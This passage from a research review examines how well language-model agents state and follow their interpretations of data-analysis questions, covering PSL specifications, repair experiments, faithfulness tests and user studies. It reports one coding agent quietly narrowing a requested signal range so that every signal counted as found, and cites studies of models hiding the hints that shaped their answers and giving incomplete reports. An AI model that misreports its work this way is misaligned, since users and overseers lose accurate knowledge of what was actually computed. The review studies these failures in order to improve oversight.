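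The researchers also gave models definitions and examples of each kind of error and asked them which kinds appeared in each of 420 specifications. The models reported structural errors much more often than people did. GPT-4o, for example, reported schema errors about 15 times as often, but it reported misread objectives and constraints somewhat less often than people did.

The paper's kappa of about 0.23, which it describes as only fair agreement on this task, is an average of midpoints. For each kind of error, the paper gives the lowest and highest kappa that the two flagging rates would allow and takes the midpoint. For Claude's reports of misread objectives and constraints, the range runs from about 0 to 0.87. The average is therefore weak evidence of whether models and people flagged the same specifications, but the difference in flagging rates is enough to show that the models were unreliable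 on structural errors.

Newer models may not be much better at catching silent misreadings. In the mutual-fund study by Yadav and colleagues, the judge was a much newer model, but it accepted most answers that rested on an unstated choice between reasonable readings.

### Repair by someone who knows the error

Since the models were poor at diagnosis, Gathani and colleagues had people do it. For each of the 578 incorrect specifications, the repair worked as follows:

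1. People compared the specification with the ground truth and identified the category of error.
2. The model that had written it received the name and description of the error, a short instruction for fixing it, and two or three examples of similar errors with their corrections. It also received the description of the data and PSL's schema.
3. The model wrote a new specification.
4. Two people compared the result with the ground truth again.

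The paper reports that repair raised the share of correct specifications from 52.42% to 80.42%, leaving 238 wrong. But its breakdown by dataset implies a higher total. After repair, one dataset had 82 incorrect specifications, another had 79, and the other three had at least 57 each. That makes at least 332 wrong, so at most 72.7% were correct. Repair still helped considerably, but the size of the gain is uncertain.

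Repair also introduced new errors. One question was what would happen if customers with one product had more, with all other customers kept in the analysis. During repair, a model moved the one-product condition from the experiment to the scope, which dropped all other customers from the data. The paper records about a dozen such errors, none of which had appeared in the original specifications. GPT-4o also began adding unneeded blocks to the objective.

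The models made these mistakes because they rewrote the whole specification to fix one part of it. Gathani and colleagues propose having the model fill in only the faulty field, or checking each block against the schema after a repair. The first fix is simple to enforce because the fields are named, so a program can compare the old and new versions and reject changes to any other field. This would be harder for code, where changing one condition can require edits in several places.

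It is less clear that specifications were easier to repair than code would have been. Gathani and colleagues argue that directly generated code contains no property to correct, only code to rewrite. But their own automated judge compared such code with the ground-truth intent and identified the mismatched components in close agreement with a person. A model given the right interpretation could therefore locate many of the errors in code as well. The researchers could have passed those findings back to the models and asked for corrected programs, as they did with the specifications. Without that comparison, the rise in correctness shows that models can use a precise diagnosis, but not how much the specification contributed.

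The procedure is in one respect more realistic than it seems, because real users know what they meant even though they have no answer key. The head of finance who wanted refunds as a share of revenue can recognize "returned orders ÷ orders" as the wrong measure without an annotator's help. The annotators stand in for a user who reads every field carefully and understands what each one does. Gathani and colleagues say the essential next step is to find out how closely real users match that ideal.

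### Why the two studies can't be compared directly

It is tempting to set the high error rates of direct generation beside the 80.42% and credit the specification with the difference. The studies differ in too many ways for that:

| | Direct generation | Specifications |
|---|---|---|
| Questions per model | 150 | 405 |
| Version of Claude | Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 4 |
| What the model received besides the question | Column names and types | A description of the data, the type of analysis, PSL's schema and worked examples |
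| Scoring | A language model | Two people |
| Help with errors | None | The category of error, instructions and examples |
| Code for the calculation | Written by the model for each question | Written once by the compiler's designers |

Gathani and colleagues say they report the two evaluations separately and don't compare them, but they argue in their discussion that specifications help with the components that direct generation handles worst.

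The models also had help with the type of analysis before they wrote a specification. Models and annotators disagreed about the type in 119 cases. The researchers reviewed these cases, found the models wrong in 102 and the annotators wrong in 17, and supplied the better label each time. An ordinary user would have no such reviewer, so a model that mistook a request to find the best price for a request to test one price would then specify the wrong analysis.

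The last row of the table matters because a fixed compiler could improve results even if nobody saw the specification. In the sales-target example from the previous section, part of the gap between GPT-5's result and the compiler's came from GPT-5's coarse search. Reading a specification wouldn't have revealed that flaw, since the specification doesn't describe the search, but a well-tested search function would have fixed it.

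An experiment could separate the two effects by having one group of models write a specification and then their own code, and another group call the compiler's functions without writing a human-readable specification. Neither study includes either group.

The ground truth is also less certain than a single error rate implies. The two annotators initially disagreed on 179 of the 405 questions (44.2%), and a third annotator had to settle 19 of them. Most disagreements came from ambiguous questions rather than careless annotation. Often the annotators couldn't tell whether a question concerned a subgroup or the whole dataset, or whether it asked about particular values or a range.

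When people who know the task well disagree this often, a model that departs from the final answer may have chosen the interpretation that one of them first chose. The researchers' list of errors includes 13 specifications in which the model's interpretation was "different than ground-truth but correct". Removing those 13 would hardly change the results, but they are only the cases that the annotators accepted as correct after settling on another answer.

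If two annotators read almost half of the questions differently, users presumably do too, and no single default will suit them all. This disagreement makes the error rates a weaker measure of the models' skill, but it strengthens the case for showing users which interpretation the model chose. A defensible interpretation can be as harmful as an indefensible one if it isn't the one the user wanted.

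Gathani and colleagues also consider an alternative, an agent that runs its code, looks at the result and corrects itself. They argue that this loop can fix crashes but not a missing constraint, because code without the constraint runs normally and gives the agent nothing to correct. They regard loops and specifications as complementary. Their argument holds for loops that depend on error messages, but an agent could also reread the question and compare it with its code. Neither study tested this, though the results on automated checking suggest that such an agent would catch some misreadings and raise many false alarms.

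### A controlled comparison from program analysis

*Less Is More* (Narasimhan, 2026) makes the kind of comparison that the what-if studies lack, though in a different field. The task was to answer questions about a program's code, such as how a user's input reaches the database. A tool called Joern turns the program into a graph, which the analyst queries in a specialized language that few people know.

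Four models attempted the same 20 tasks in three ways, with the same limit on retries after an error:

- **Direct query.** The model wrote the query itself, with a reference guide and examples.
- **Specification.** The model filled in a JSON form, and a fixed program turned the form into a query.
- **Agent.** The model called a set of analysis tools one after another and then wrote an answer.

| Model | Direct query correct | Specification correct | Agent correct | Specifications that ran |
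|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 43.3% | 58.3% | 25.0% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 30.0% | 55.0% | No usable result | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 31.7% | 35.0% | 15.0% | 65.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.0% | 35.0% | 15.0% | 53.3% |

The two large models did 15 and 25 percentage points better with the specification. The small models gained only 3 to 5 points because many of their forms were invalid. Their valid forms gave the right result more than half the time, although these may have come from the easier tasks. The agents did worst and used about eight times as many tokens. The comparison put the agents at some disadvantage because their written answers had to match the output of a reference query.

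Almost all of the large models' direct queries ran, but most returned the wrong result. With the specification, 42% to 45% of the trials still returned a wrong result without an error message. The fixed program removed the unfamiliar query language as a source of mistakes, but it did not correct the models' choices.

In one example from Narasimhan's paper, a user asks how input reaches "the database query" in a function called processOrder. The model must still decide which instruction in the program counts as the database query, and it enters `execute` in the form. The query language no longer matters at that point, but the choice could be wrong. A programmer who knows the code could check the name at a glance in the form, more easily than in the middle of a long query. The experiment didn't test this, because nobody reviewed the forms.

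The size of the gain is uncertain. With 20 tasks, 15 points is three tasks and 25 points is five, and repeating each task three times adds little information because the models ran with almost no randomness. The fixed program also covered every task in the test, whereas a real user might ask for something the form can't express. All four models date from 2024, so newer ones may be better at writing the query language and gain less from avoiding it.

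Evidence from a better-known pair of languages suggests a smaller effect. *DSL or Code?* (2026) compares ordinary Python code with AMPL, a declarative language for optimization problems, as ways for a model to write down problems such as how to allocate limited supplies. Across more than eleven thousand outputs from GPT and Gemini models, Python gave no statistically significant gain in correctness over AMPL. If the main benefit of the declarative form is that people can read it, these results suggest they can have that benefit with no detectable loss of accuracy.

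### Describing the data first

A specification records how the agent interpreted the question. An agent can also misinterpret the data, especially in spreadsheets, where one sheet may hold several tables and a single table may be spread across repeated blocks. Yuan, Ranka and colleagues, in *Walk Before You Run* (2026), tested whether agents do better if they first write a structured description of the data, listing its tables, columns, identifiers and relationships. They compared three conditions:

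1. The agent received only the files.
2. It received the files and wrote its own description before it saw the questions.
3. It received the files and a correct description that people had prepared.

The correct description contained no answers or hints. The agents were GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the data came from a vitamin D study and 12 tasks in DSBench, a benchmark of data-analysis problems. On the vitamin D workbook, accuracy rose from the first condition to the second and again to the third. On DSBench, descriptions helped most with the medium and hard tasks, but not every time. The paper works through two of the hard tasks in detail:

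| Task | Agent | Files only | Own description | Correct description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find and fix errors in a financial model | GPT-5.4 | 15 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Assign vehicles to service depots | Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 of 9 | 7 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Assign vehicles to service depots | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 of 9 | 9 of 9 | 7 of 9 |

In the depot task, vehicles that exceed one depot's capacity move to the nearest depot with room. Given only the files, Claude recognized which depots belonged together but didn't finish reassigning the vehicles. After writing its own description, it completed the reassignments and got the right cost. Writing the description plausibly improved the analysis.

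Claude's further gain with the correct description is harder to attribute to better understanding. In its earlier attempt, it had calculated two of the answers correctly but picked the wrong letters from the multiple-choice list. With the correct description, it picked the right letters.

Gemini did worse with the correct description than with its own. It sent vehicles to the wrong depot and carried the mistake into the next question. Yuan and colleagues suggest that writing a description makes an agent look closely at the data, while an agent that receives one may rely on it without checking. The difference was only two questions out of nine, so it could also be chance.

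The study didn't give all agents the same amount of computation, so those that wrote a specification also had more opportunity to think. Some of the benefit may come from this extra work rather than from having a specification to consult. A condition in which agents spend the same effort on unstructured notes would help separate the two.

The agents' descriptions were often incomplete. They usually captured the visible tables but missed how the tables were related. In the depot workbook, Claude listed one relationship where the correct description has five. Someone who knows the data could correct such a description once and reuse it for many questions, which is more practical than reviewing a new specification each time. The experiment's third condition imitates this, but no expert reviewed an agent's description.

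A correct description also doesn't settle every interpretation. One question in the financial task depended on whether to subtract depreciation, the yearly loss in value of equipment, from a company's earnings. With both its own description and the correct one, GPT-5.4 followed the general accounting rule and mistakenly subtracted it, even though operating costs in this workbook already included it. GPT's agent mode, which works through a task with tools, read the workbook correctly.

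### Planning before the analysis

In *Dual-Axis Benchmark and Preventive Scaffold* (2026), Chen and Arifuzzaman studied a planning step closer to a specification. Their agents had to prepare raw data for analysis, and the data contained traps. For example, a file on the S&P 500 share index lists all the companies for a date in one cell, separated by commas. An agent that expects one company per cell could keep only the first and produce a normal-looking table about a single stock.

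The benchmark has ten groups of tasks with 33 variants. It separately scores whether the resulting data is correct and whether the agent warned about the traps. Warnings matter because a user who reads one can question the result.

The researchers compared Claude Haiku 4.5 working alone with the same model in a four-stage process. First, the model reads the task and writes down its goals, the files it may need and the topics its answer should cover. It then does the work, with instructions to depart from the plan if the data contradicts it. The third stage checks the submitted answer and the format of the files. If either fails, the model tries again with corrections or refers the task to a person.

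| Agent | Mean task score | Share of relevant warnings given |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 alone | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Haiku 4.5 with the four stages | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Sonnet 4.6, a larger model, alone | 0.82 | 0.85 |

Both gains for Haiku are statistically significant over 39 combinations of task and prompt, each run three times. The model also gave more warnings about traps the prompt hadn't mentioned, with the share rising from 0.57 to 0.74. Chen and Arifuzzaman conclude that the smaller model could detect many of these problems but didn't report them until the process prompted it to. This supports the suggestion in an earlier section that agents disclose more when the format has a place for it.

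Not all of the improvement in the task score came from planning. The researchers went through the transcripts and divided the gain of 0.181 points as follows:

| Source | Change in score | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Planning led to a good answer on the first attempt | +0.103 | 57% |
| The process accepted answers with a formatting fault | +0.087 | 48% |
| The check led to a successful retry | +0.011 | 6% |
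| Tasks on which the process did worse | −0.019 | −10% |

Almost half of the gain comes from formatting rather than interpretation. Haiku had often wrapped an acceptable answer in an extra layer of formatting. The original scoring program rejected these answers, but the new process read them correctly. The researchers could rescore only about 30% of the rejected answers, so they can only estimate that formatting alone accounts for between 14% and 71% of the gain.

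The retries helped very little, which fits Gathani and colleagues' argument about self-correcting loops. The check examined the submitted answer but ran no tests on the data, so it was unlikely to catch a wrong assumption. Planning helped because it came before the agent had committed to an interpretation.

The increase in warnings also needs careful interpretation, because the scoring program searched the answers for particular keywords and didn't penalize needless warnings. A process that only made the model mention more possible problems would also score better. For a few groups of tasks, the instructions for planning and checking shared some words with the scoring program's subject matter. When the researchers left those groups out, the gain remained, at between 0.125 and 0.165.

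The process didn't help two weaker models. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave up after a few steps when it had no plan and wandered when it had one. GPT-4o mini filled its context window with tool output before it could submit a clean answer. These results, along with the invalid forms that small models produced in Narasimhan's experiment, suggest that an intermediate step helps only models that can already complete it properly and follow it. The researchers haven't tested whether the process would also improve a stronger model such as Sonnet.

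On some tasks, Haiku did worse with the process than without it. In some of these, the plan mentioned a decision the agent would have to make but left it open. In others, the plan stated the right constraint, but the agent ignored it and the later check missed the discrepancy, so a person who had approved the plan would have approved an analysis that the agent never ran.

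## Does the specification show everything the agent decided?

Two tests help to show whether a stated interpretation is faithful, meaning that it matches what the agent computes. They adapt criteria that *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) proposes for the reasoning that language models write out before they answer:

- **Sufficiency.** Anyone who carries out the statement on the same data gets the agent's result.
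- **Necessity.** If someone changes the statement, the calculation changes to match.

If an agent states that it measured refunds as a share of revenue but its query counted returned orders, the statement isn't sufficient to reproduce the result. A colleague who follows it gets 12% and 6% instead of the agent's 80 and 40. If the query did compute refunds as a share of revenue, but the agent wrote the statement afterwards as a description, the statement is sufficient but not necessary, because the head of finance could change "revenue" to "orders" in it without changing the query.

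### Plans followed by separately written code

When a model writes a plan in plain language and then code from it, nothing forces the code to follow the plan. In *Agentic AI for Gravitational Wave Data Analysis*, Inguglia (2026) gave two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, the same written instructions for testing a search for black-hole mergers. The agents had to add 100 artificial signals to simulated detector noise and count how many the search found. A signal counted as found if its strength relative to the noise exceeded 8.

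For the second run, Inguglia asked for signals with strengths from 7 to 50. Codex used that range and missed one signal, which came out at 7.97. Claude Code raised the minimum to 8 without saying so and found all 100 signals. Anyone who read the instructions alongside that result would think the search had found every signal down to a strength of 7. Inguglia calls this a difference in interpretation because the instructions didn't explain how the range related to the threshold, but they did give the range, and Claude Code changed it.

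In the first run, Claude Code had also silently corrected three mistakes in the instructions, which, for example, numbered the files from 1 when the actual numbering started at 0. Codex made the same corrections but reported them. The experiment covers only one task and two runs, so it shows that such departures happen but not how often.

An agent can also make choices in its code that the plan never mentions. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026), in *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, gave agents the data and a description of the methods from 48 social-science papers, without the original code or results. The best agent's coefficients were within 1.96 standard errors of the published ones more than 80% of the time. An AI system that traced the discrepancies attributed most to gaps in the papers' accounts of their methods and fewer to agents misunderstanding or ignoring the description.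 A plan short enough for a user to read will probably leave more gaps than a published paper. The agent may also fill them differently each time. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) found that the output of model-written analyses varied even between runs with identical settings.

Rewriting a request can lose information before the model writes any code. Xu, Lin and Ma (2026), in *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So*, compared ways of telling a model which of two interpretations a user had picked. When they added the choice to the original request as one clause, models computed the chosen interpretation correctly 80.7% of the time. When a model rewrote the request to include the choice, accuracy was 8.5 to 10.5 percentage points lower. The rewrite usually kept the choice but lost something else, most often a formula, an output column or a join.

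### A form, a query and an explanation

Named fields don't remove this gap if a model still writes the query separately. Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Queries to Insights*, built a system that answers questions about 4.4 million crash records from Wisconsin. It works in stages:

1. A model fills in a form with the measure, filters, grouping, period and ranking.
2. The model writes an SQL query from the question and the form. If the two conflict, the question takes precedence.
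3. A fixed program checks that the query only reads data, uses columns that exist and follows the database's syntax.
4. The database runs the query, and a model explains the result in a few sentences.

One question was how many pedestrian crashes occurred in each season in Milwaukee County in 2023. The query passed the checks but grouped the crashes by month. This mistake was fairly harmless, because a user could add up the months to get 141 crashes each in summer and fall, 130 in spring and 123 in winter.

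The explanation was more misleading. It gave the total as 544 instead of 535 and listed February as the lowest month, with 39 crashes, although January had 32. It also described crashes as peaking in July and August, with 58 and 50, but the winter total implies that December had 52, so August wasn't the second-highest month. A user who read only the explanation would conclude that summer was the worst season, although fall had just as many crashes.

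The explaining model received the question and the results but not the query, so it had no direct information about what the query had computed. The same is true of any system that builds its explanations this way.

Zhu and colleagues tested nine models, all small enough to run on the agency's own computers. The best one produced 297 queries that ran, of which 55 returned the wrong result. A model acting as judge accepted 33 of those 55, and still accepted 31 after it received definitions from the data dictionary. Larger models describe their queries more reliably. Xu and colleagues had four recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, write a query and an explanation together. According to a judge model, the stated interpretation matched the query in 99% to 100% of responses.

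### Whether written reasoning reflects what drove the answer

A plan often gives reasons as well as steps, and those reasons may not be the real ones. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers added a hint toward a particular answer to the prompt. Models frequently gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint in their reasoning. In data analysis, a user might ask which region has the worse returns problem and add, "I suspect it's the South." The agent could choose the share of orders returned because it makes the South look worse, but call it the standard measure in the plan.

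*Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes two other experiments that test whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning. In one, researchers insert a mistake into the reasoning and check whether the answer changes. In the other, they ask for the answer without reasoning and compare it with the original. If the answer stays the same, the model may not have needed the reasoning. The results varied across models and tasks. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do well, so a plan may guide the code more in a long analysis than in a simple count.

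An agent's final report can also mislead by leaving things out. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026) compared readers who saw only a coding agent's report with readers who saw the full record of its work. Across three agents, readers who saw only the report were 39 to 49 percentage points less accurate when answering questions about the work. Information missing from the report accounted for 19 to 28 of those points, more than any other cause.

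These findings matter most for free-text plans, because a model can choose an analysis first and then write a plan to fit it. A compiler uses only the specification. If the model enters "orders returned ÷ orders", the compiler will calculate that measure, whatever led the model to enter it.

### What a query hides in plain sight

An SQL query passes both tests, since it is what the database runs. People without technical training often find one hard to interpret, as *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026) notes, and even someone who knows SQL can miss a choice that depends on a single word. Xu and colleagues give examples from BIRD, the text-to-SQL benchmark:

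| Question, shortened | Result of BIRD's own query | Result of another reasonable reading |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the tallest superhero? | 1 hero | 2 heroes of equal height |
| How many banned cards have a white border? | 258 | 89 |
| How many accounts in North Bohemia made a transaction with bank AB? | 2,260 | 55 |

In the first example, the query sorts the heroes by height and keeps one row, which hides the tie. In the other two, the queries count rows after a join, so they count an account with many transactions many times. The 55 comes from counting each account once. A reader would notice the problem only if they knew that the join repeats accounts, which the query doesn't show.

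Xu and colleagues wrote a program that translates a query back into words. It states how the query handles joins, ties, missing values and every other step, and always produces the same text for the same query. Four models answered 96% to 100% of a set of BIRD questions correctly from these descriptions, compared with 49% to 74% from the original wording. The descriptions therefore contain nearly all the information needed to answer the questions. They are probably tedious to read, because they spell out details that most people would take for granted.

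Making the text more natural means using a language model again. The system in *Text-to-SQL Domain Adaptation via Human-LLM Collaborative Data Annotation* (2025) uses templates to describe each part of a query, then has a model paraphrase the result. When the templates don't cover a query, the model writes the explanation. Both the paraphrasing and the model-written explanations could introduce errors that templates alone would have avoided.

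### What a compiled specification leaves out

A compiled specification passes both tests if the compiler is correct. A bug, however, could make many specifications misleading at once.

Readers also need to know the language's rules. In PSL, the language for what-if analysis, a scope takes effect only if the experiment refers to it. That reference was missing in 29 of the incorrect specifications that Gathani and colleagues examined. Most readers would take a scope of "France" to mean that only customers in France were analyzed, and could approve the specification even though the compiler would analyze customers in every country. Rejecting any scope that no experiment uses would prevent this.

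**Rejected interpretations.** A field in the specification holds one entry. It doesn't show what else the model could have written there, or whether the entry came from the user or the model. In the churn example, the objective "minimize" looks the same either way.

Xu and colleagues measured how often models report this information. They wrote 204 requests that each left one choice open, and told the models to state any assumption that the request didn't settle and to add queries for other interpretations. Depending on the model, responses pointed out the open choice for only 38% to 70% of the requests. When a model left out an interpretation, it could compute it correctly on request in 72% to 94% of cases, so most of the omissions weren't due to a lack of ability. A specification with a field for alternatives might therefore prompt models to report more of them, although the study didn't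 test specifications.

PSL doesn't record why the model chose each entry. Gathani and colleagues suggest a future layer to record causal assumptions, uncertainty and the origin of each decision. Any explanations the model writes in free text would be open to the same doubts as its other written reasoning.

A reader may not notice the defaults that the compiler adds. For example, if the specification has no scope, the analysis covers the whole dataset, and a reader has to know that rule to notice the choice. The predictive model's settings are also optional. A compiler could write all its defaults into the specification before showing it, but this would make the document longer.

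The specification gives the predictive model's name but not its effect on the answer. Suppose a shop has charged between $10 and $20 for a product, selling 100 units at $10 and five fewer for each extra dollar. The owner asks what would happen at $8. Linear regression extends the trend and predicts 110 units. A random forest averages past sales, so it can't predict more than 100. The two specifications differ only in the model's name, so an owner who doesn't know what the names mean can't tell that the choice of model determines whether cutting the price from $10 to $8 appears to raise sales.

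**What a column means.** In the returns example, the measure is refunds divided by revenue, and North is worse than South, at 12% against 6%. The refunds column may or may not include pending refunds, and every field in the specification would look the same either way. If $8,000 of North's $12,000 in refunds is pending and the retailer wants only completed refunds, North's figure drops to 4%. If all of South's refunds are complete, its figure stays at 6%, which makes South worse.

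The crash database can mislead readers in similar ways. Its `CYCLFLAG` column marks motorcycles, while bicycles have a separate column, `BIKEFLAG`. A reader who saw `CYCLFLAG = 'Y'` in a specification could easily take it to mean cyclists. Many columns that record a contributing factor, such as alcohol, also never contain the value "N". Nine of the reference queries that a language model drafted for the crash benchmark filtered for "N" and so couldn't find the crashes they were meant to select. `ALCFLAG = 'N'` looks like a sensible way to ask for crashes without alcohol, so only a reader who knows the stored values would notice the error.

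Errors can also arise before the specification is written, when someone combines several tables into one dataset. Fekete, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Data Interaction, Exploration, and Visualization Systems in the AI Era*, warn that hiding the joins between tables can cause subtle errors of meaning. If a retailer's dataset lists each order once per item, a specification for "share of orders returned" will count orders with several items more than once. The specification won't show this repetition, because its dataset field contains only the name of the combined file.

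### When the language defines a vague word

A specification language can contain only the terms its designers gave it, so they have to decide what vague words may mean. One question in the benchmark by Gathani and colleagues concerned "customers with higher estimated salary". PSL's scope field couldn't express this at first, so the researchers added functions that let a specification select customers whose salary is at or above the third quartile (the top quarter).

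That is only one reasonable interpretation. If eight customers have estimated salaries of $20,000, $30,000, $40,000, $50,000, $60,000, $70,000, $80,000 and $150,000, two are in the top quarter, three earn more than the average of $62,500, and four earn more than the median of $55,000. The user might also have meant a fixed threshold, such as the salary that qualifies a customer for a premium account.

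The specification shows that the agent chose the top quarter, which is better than hiding the threshold in code. But the specification language may influence that choice. If the language has a ready-made term for quartiles and the worked examples use it, models may apply it whenever a question contains "higher" or "large". Users would then see a precise definition that nobody had chosen for their question.

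In the crash system, the vague word is "worst". Zhu and colleagues ranked counties by total severity points, with 5 points for each fatal crash, 1 for each crash without injuries, and values in between for other injury crashes. Five crashes without injuries therefore count as much as one fatal crash, and counties with many crashes tend to rank high. Milwaukee County ranks first. Ranking counties by how severe a typical crash is would require the average points per crash, which could put a rural county first.

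### Questions the language can't express

If a specification language has no way to express part of a question, the model has to either refuse or write the closest thing the language allows. The second option is risky because the compiler will run the specification as written, and the result will answer a different question.

Gathani and colleagues list time, cause and effect, and chains of several analyses as gaps in their benchmark, and propose extending PSL to cover them. Suppose a bank asks, "If we halve complaints this quarter, when will churn start to fall?" PSL can express a 50% reduction in complaints and predict churn afterwards, but has no terms for delays. The interface would show a lower churn rate but not when to expect it.

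Causal questions are harder to spot because the closest specification looks complete. Whether a second product would make customers stay depends on assumptions about why they stay, but PSL would express that question the same way it expresses a simple prediction, as a change from one product to two. The specification has no field for those assumptions, so a reader can't see that the analysis leaves them out.

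Chaining is a smaller problem because PSL already allows it. But none of the 405 benchmark questions requires chaining, so the error rates don't show how reliably models can write specifications that use it.

Some questions can't be answered in any language because the data is missing. Zhu and colleagues give the example of crashes per resident, which requires population figures that the crash table doesn't contain. A specification could include a field listing the parts of a question it doesn't cover, such as "when churn will fall" or "population figures". PSL has no such field, and a model would have to recognize the gap before it could fill the field in.

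## Do people notice a wrong interpretation when it is put in front of them?

Gathani and colleagues did not test whether ordinary users can read a PSL specification, spot a wrong entry or correct it. The nearest evidence comes from studies that showed people written explanations, editable assumptions, plans, SQL queries or lists of analytic steps.

Most of these studies also gave participants somebody else's question, so they had no intention of their own to compare the analysis with. The results are therefore better evidence of how people catch visible mistakes than of how they catch silent misreadings.

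### Business users who expected mistakes

Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, asked marketing and sales professionals to find the flaws in eight AI analyses. Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 model, had analyzed 27 weeks of sales and marketing data from a hypothetical TV company and described its methods and results in plain language. Virk and Liu hid the code and corrected the descriptions wherever they didn't match it, so participants read accurate accounts of what the code did, which real users aren't guaranteed to get.

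The first survey had ten participants. All used marketing data at least monthly, and none had worked in programming or data science. Each task included a highlighted warning that the AI often makes mistakes. Participants had to restate the method in their own words before criticizing it, and the three best performers earned a $6 bonus on top of their $8 payment.

Even so, they caught no flaw consistently. Only one person noticed many of the flaws, and nobody noticed some that could have led to a bad decision. Four examples show the range:

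| What the AI had to do | Flaw in its analysis | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Add variables that help predict sales | Left out useful ones, such as delayed effects of marketing | Nobody named a missing variable |
| Find the settings that maximize sales, "within reasonable ranges" | Never went beyond past values | Nobody |
| Explain sudden peaks in sales | Ignored holidays | Most people missed it |
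| Estimate the gain from the best price between $800 and $1,200 | Tested only $1,000 | 5 of 10 |

Participants objected more often to errors in the text than to omissions. A lack of technical knowledge doesn't explain this, because anyone in marketing knows that holidays affect sales, and most of the flaws participants found were technical.

The second example is more debatable than the others. "Reasonable ranges" is vague, and the AI took it to mean the range of past values. That is defensible, because predictive models are unreliable outside the data they were trained on. But a manager who planned to spend more on advertising than before would want to know about this limit, and nobody mentioned it.

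The pricing task is the closest to checking a specification. The question gives a range and the description gives a single price, so a reader only has to compare the two. Half of the participants didn't notice the difference.

Virk and Liu then recruited 18 more people and gave them new AI responses broken into separate steps. On half of the tasks, each step also came with two alternatives that the AI could have chosen. Of the 9 participants who saw only the steps, 8 noticed that the AI had tested only one price, compared with 4 of the 9 who also saw alternatives.

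These groups are too small to support firm conclusions. Neither the difference between 8 of 9 and 5 of 10 (p = 0.14) nor that between 8 of 9 and 4 of 9 (p = 0.13) is statistically significant by Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples. Separate steps also made a substantial difference only for this flaw. The result is mildly encouraging for specifications, which separate the parts of an analysis similarly, but it doesn't suggest that separation helps people notice omissions.

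The alternatives had mixed effects. On four of the eight tasks, participants who saw them found the most flaws, although those flaws had little to do with the alternatives. On three others, they found fewer flaws than participants who saw only the steps. Virk and Liu suggest that alternatives can encourage critical thinking but that many of theirs were too technical to judge. People may also skip them. Some of the nine data scientists interviewed for *Investigating Interaction Modes and User Agency in Human-LLM Collaboration* (Guo, Mohanty and colleagues, 2024) took the first of three suggested versions without exploring the others, saying they lacked time.

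### Editable assumptions compared with ordinary chat

Two years before the PSL study, Kazemitabaar and colleagues tested whether people catch more mistakes when they can edit an agent's assumptions. They compared Phasewise and Stepwise, which allow editing, with a chat assistant that listed its assumptions but didn't let users edit them. All three systems showed their assumptions, so the experiment tested editing and the features that came with it, not whether showing assumptions helps.

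The 18 participants regularly analyzed data and knew Python. Each solved two tasks with each of the three systems. The researchers had altered the datasets until the AI failed each task in ten out of ten runs on each system. One task asked for the top-rated products by Nivea, which the data listed under several sub-brands. Another asked for popular dramas with only one genre, but the data included "Unknown" as a genre.

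Participants knew they were responsible for finding mistakes. When they said they had finished, a researcher checked the answer and pointed out any remaining problems.

| | Ordinary chat | Phasewise | Stepwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks attempted | 36 | 36 | 36 |
| Hints needed after the participant said the task was done | 13 | 10 | 8 |
| Tasks never solved | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Average time per task | 543 seconds | 658 seconds | 588 seconds |

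Participants felt more in control with Phasewise and Stepwise, and found it easier to verify results and correct the AI. But they didn't solve more tasks, and the differences in hints and time were not statistically significant. We can learn little from the success rates because the hints helped people finish. It is more informative that participants declared a task done with a mistake still in it 31 times out of 108. They could read the code, and reading it was one of their main ways of checking.

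Participants' comments suggest why editing might help. One said they would accept fixed assumptions without question but looked at editable ones more critically. Another spotted the "Unknown" genre in Phasewise's summary of the column and immediately changed the assumption. But people felt more overwhelmed by information with Phasewise than with ordinary chat. Several also wanted to see a result before reviewing any assumptions, which conflicts with a remedy that depends on review before anything runs.

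*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a later paper describing three user studies, reports a similar gap between how confident people feel when checking and how accurate they are. Participants given the usual log of an agent's steps missed small errors that had a large effect. Participants using a new display, which listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, found errors faster and felt more confident, but the display had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. Faster checking is useful, but the added confidence may lead people to stop checking too soon.

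### People who can read the query

Research on SQL includes one clearer success. *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* (Ipeirotis and Zheng, 2025) reviews a study of *SQLucid*, a tool with editable explanations. Its users completed 85% of their tasks correctly, compared with 67% and 56% for users of two earlier tools, and the gap between novices and experts narrowed. SQLucid's users could also see intermediate results, so they didn't have to rely on the text alone.

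In a less encouraging experiment by Ning and colleagues, also covered in that review, people repaired faulty queries using step-by-step explanations, diagrams or a clarifying dialogue. Overall, they were no faster or more accurate than people who edited the SQL directly, although non-experts found the step-by-step explanations more useful.

Ipeirotis and Zheng then ran their own experiment with 20 people who knew SQL. Ten wrote their queries by hand. The other ten used an assistant based on GPT-4o, which displayed each query for editing and waited for the user to run it. All 20 answered the same 12 questions, with hints that named the relevant columns and operations.

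The assistant's users worked 31% faster but answered 46% of the questions correctly, compared with 64% for those who wrote SQL by hand. The accuracy difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08), and it shrinks to 14 points without one participant whose system kept timing out. Of the assistant group's 65 wrong answers, 34 came from queries that ran normally and returned a plausible result.

One question was "How many authors are named Adam?" Four of the ten people using the assistant submitted a query that searched for `'%Adam%'`, which also matches the surname Adams, so it counted 39 authors instead of 21. The error was visible in the query, and all four could read the query language.

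The experiment can't show how often people caught such errors, because the system didn't record the assistant's first version of each query. The 46% describes the queries after users had reviewed and edited them. A specification study would need to log every version to avoid this problem.

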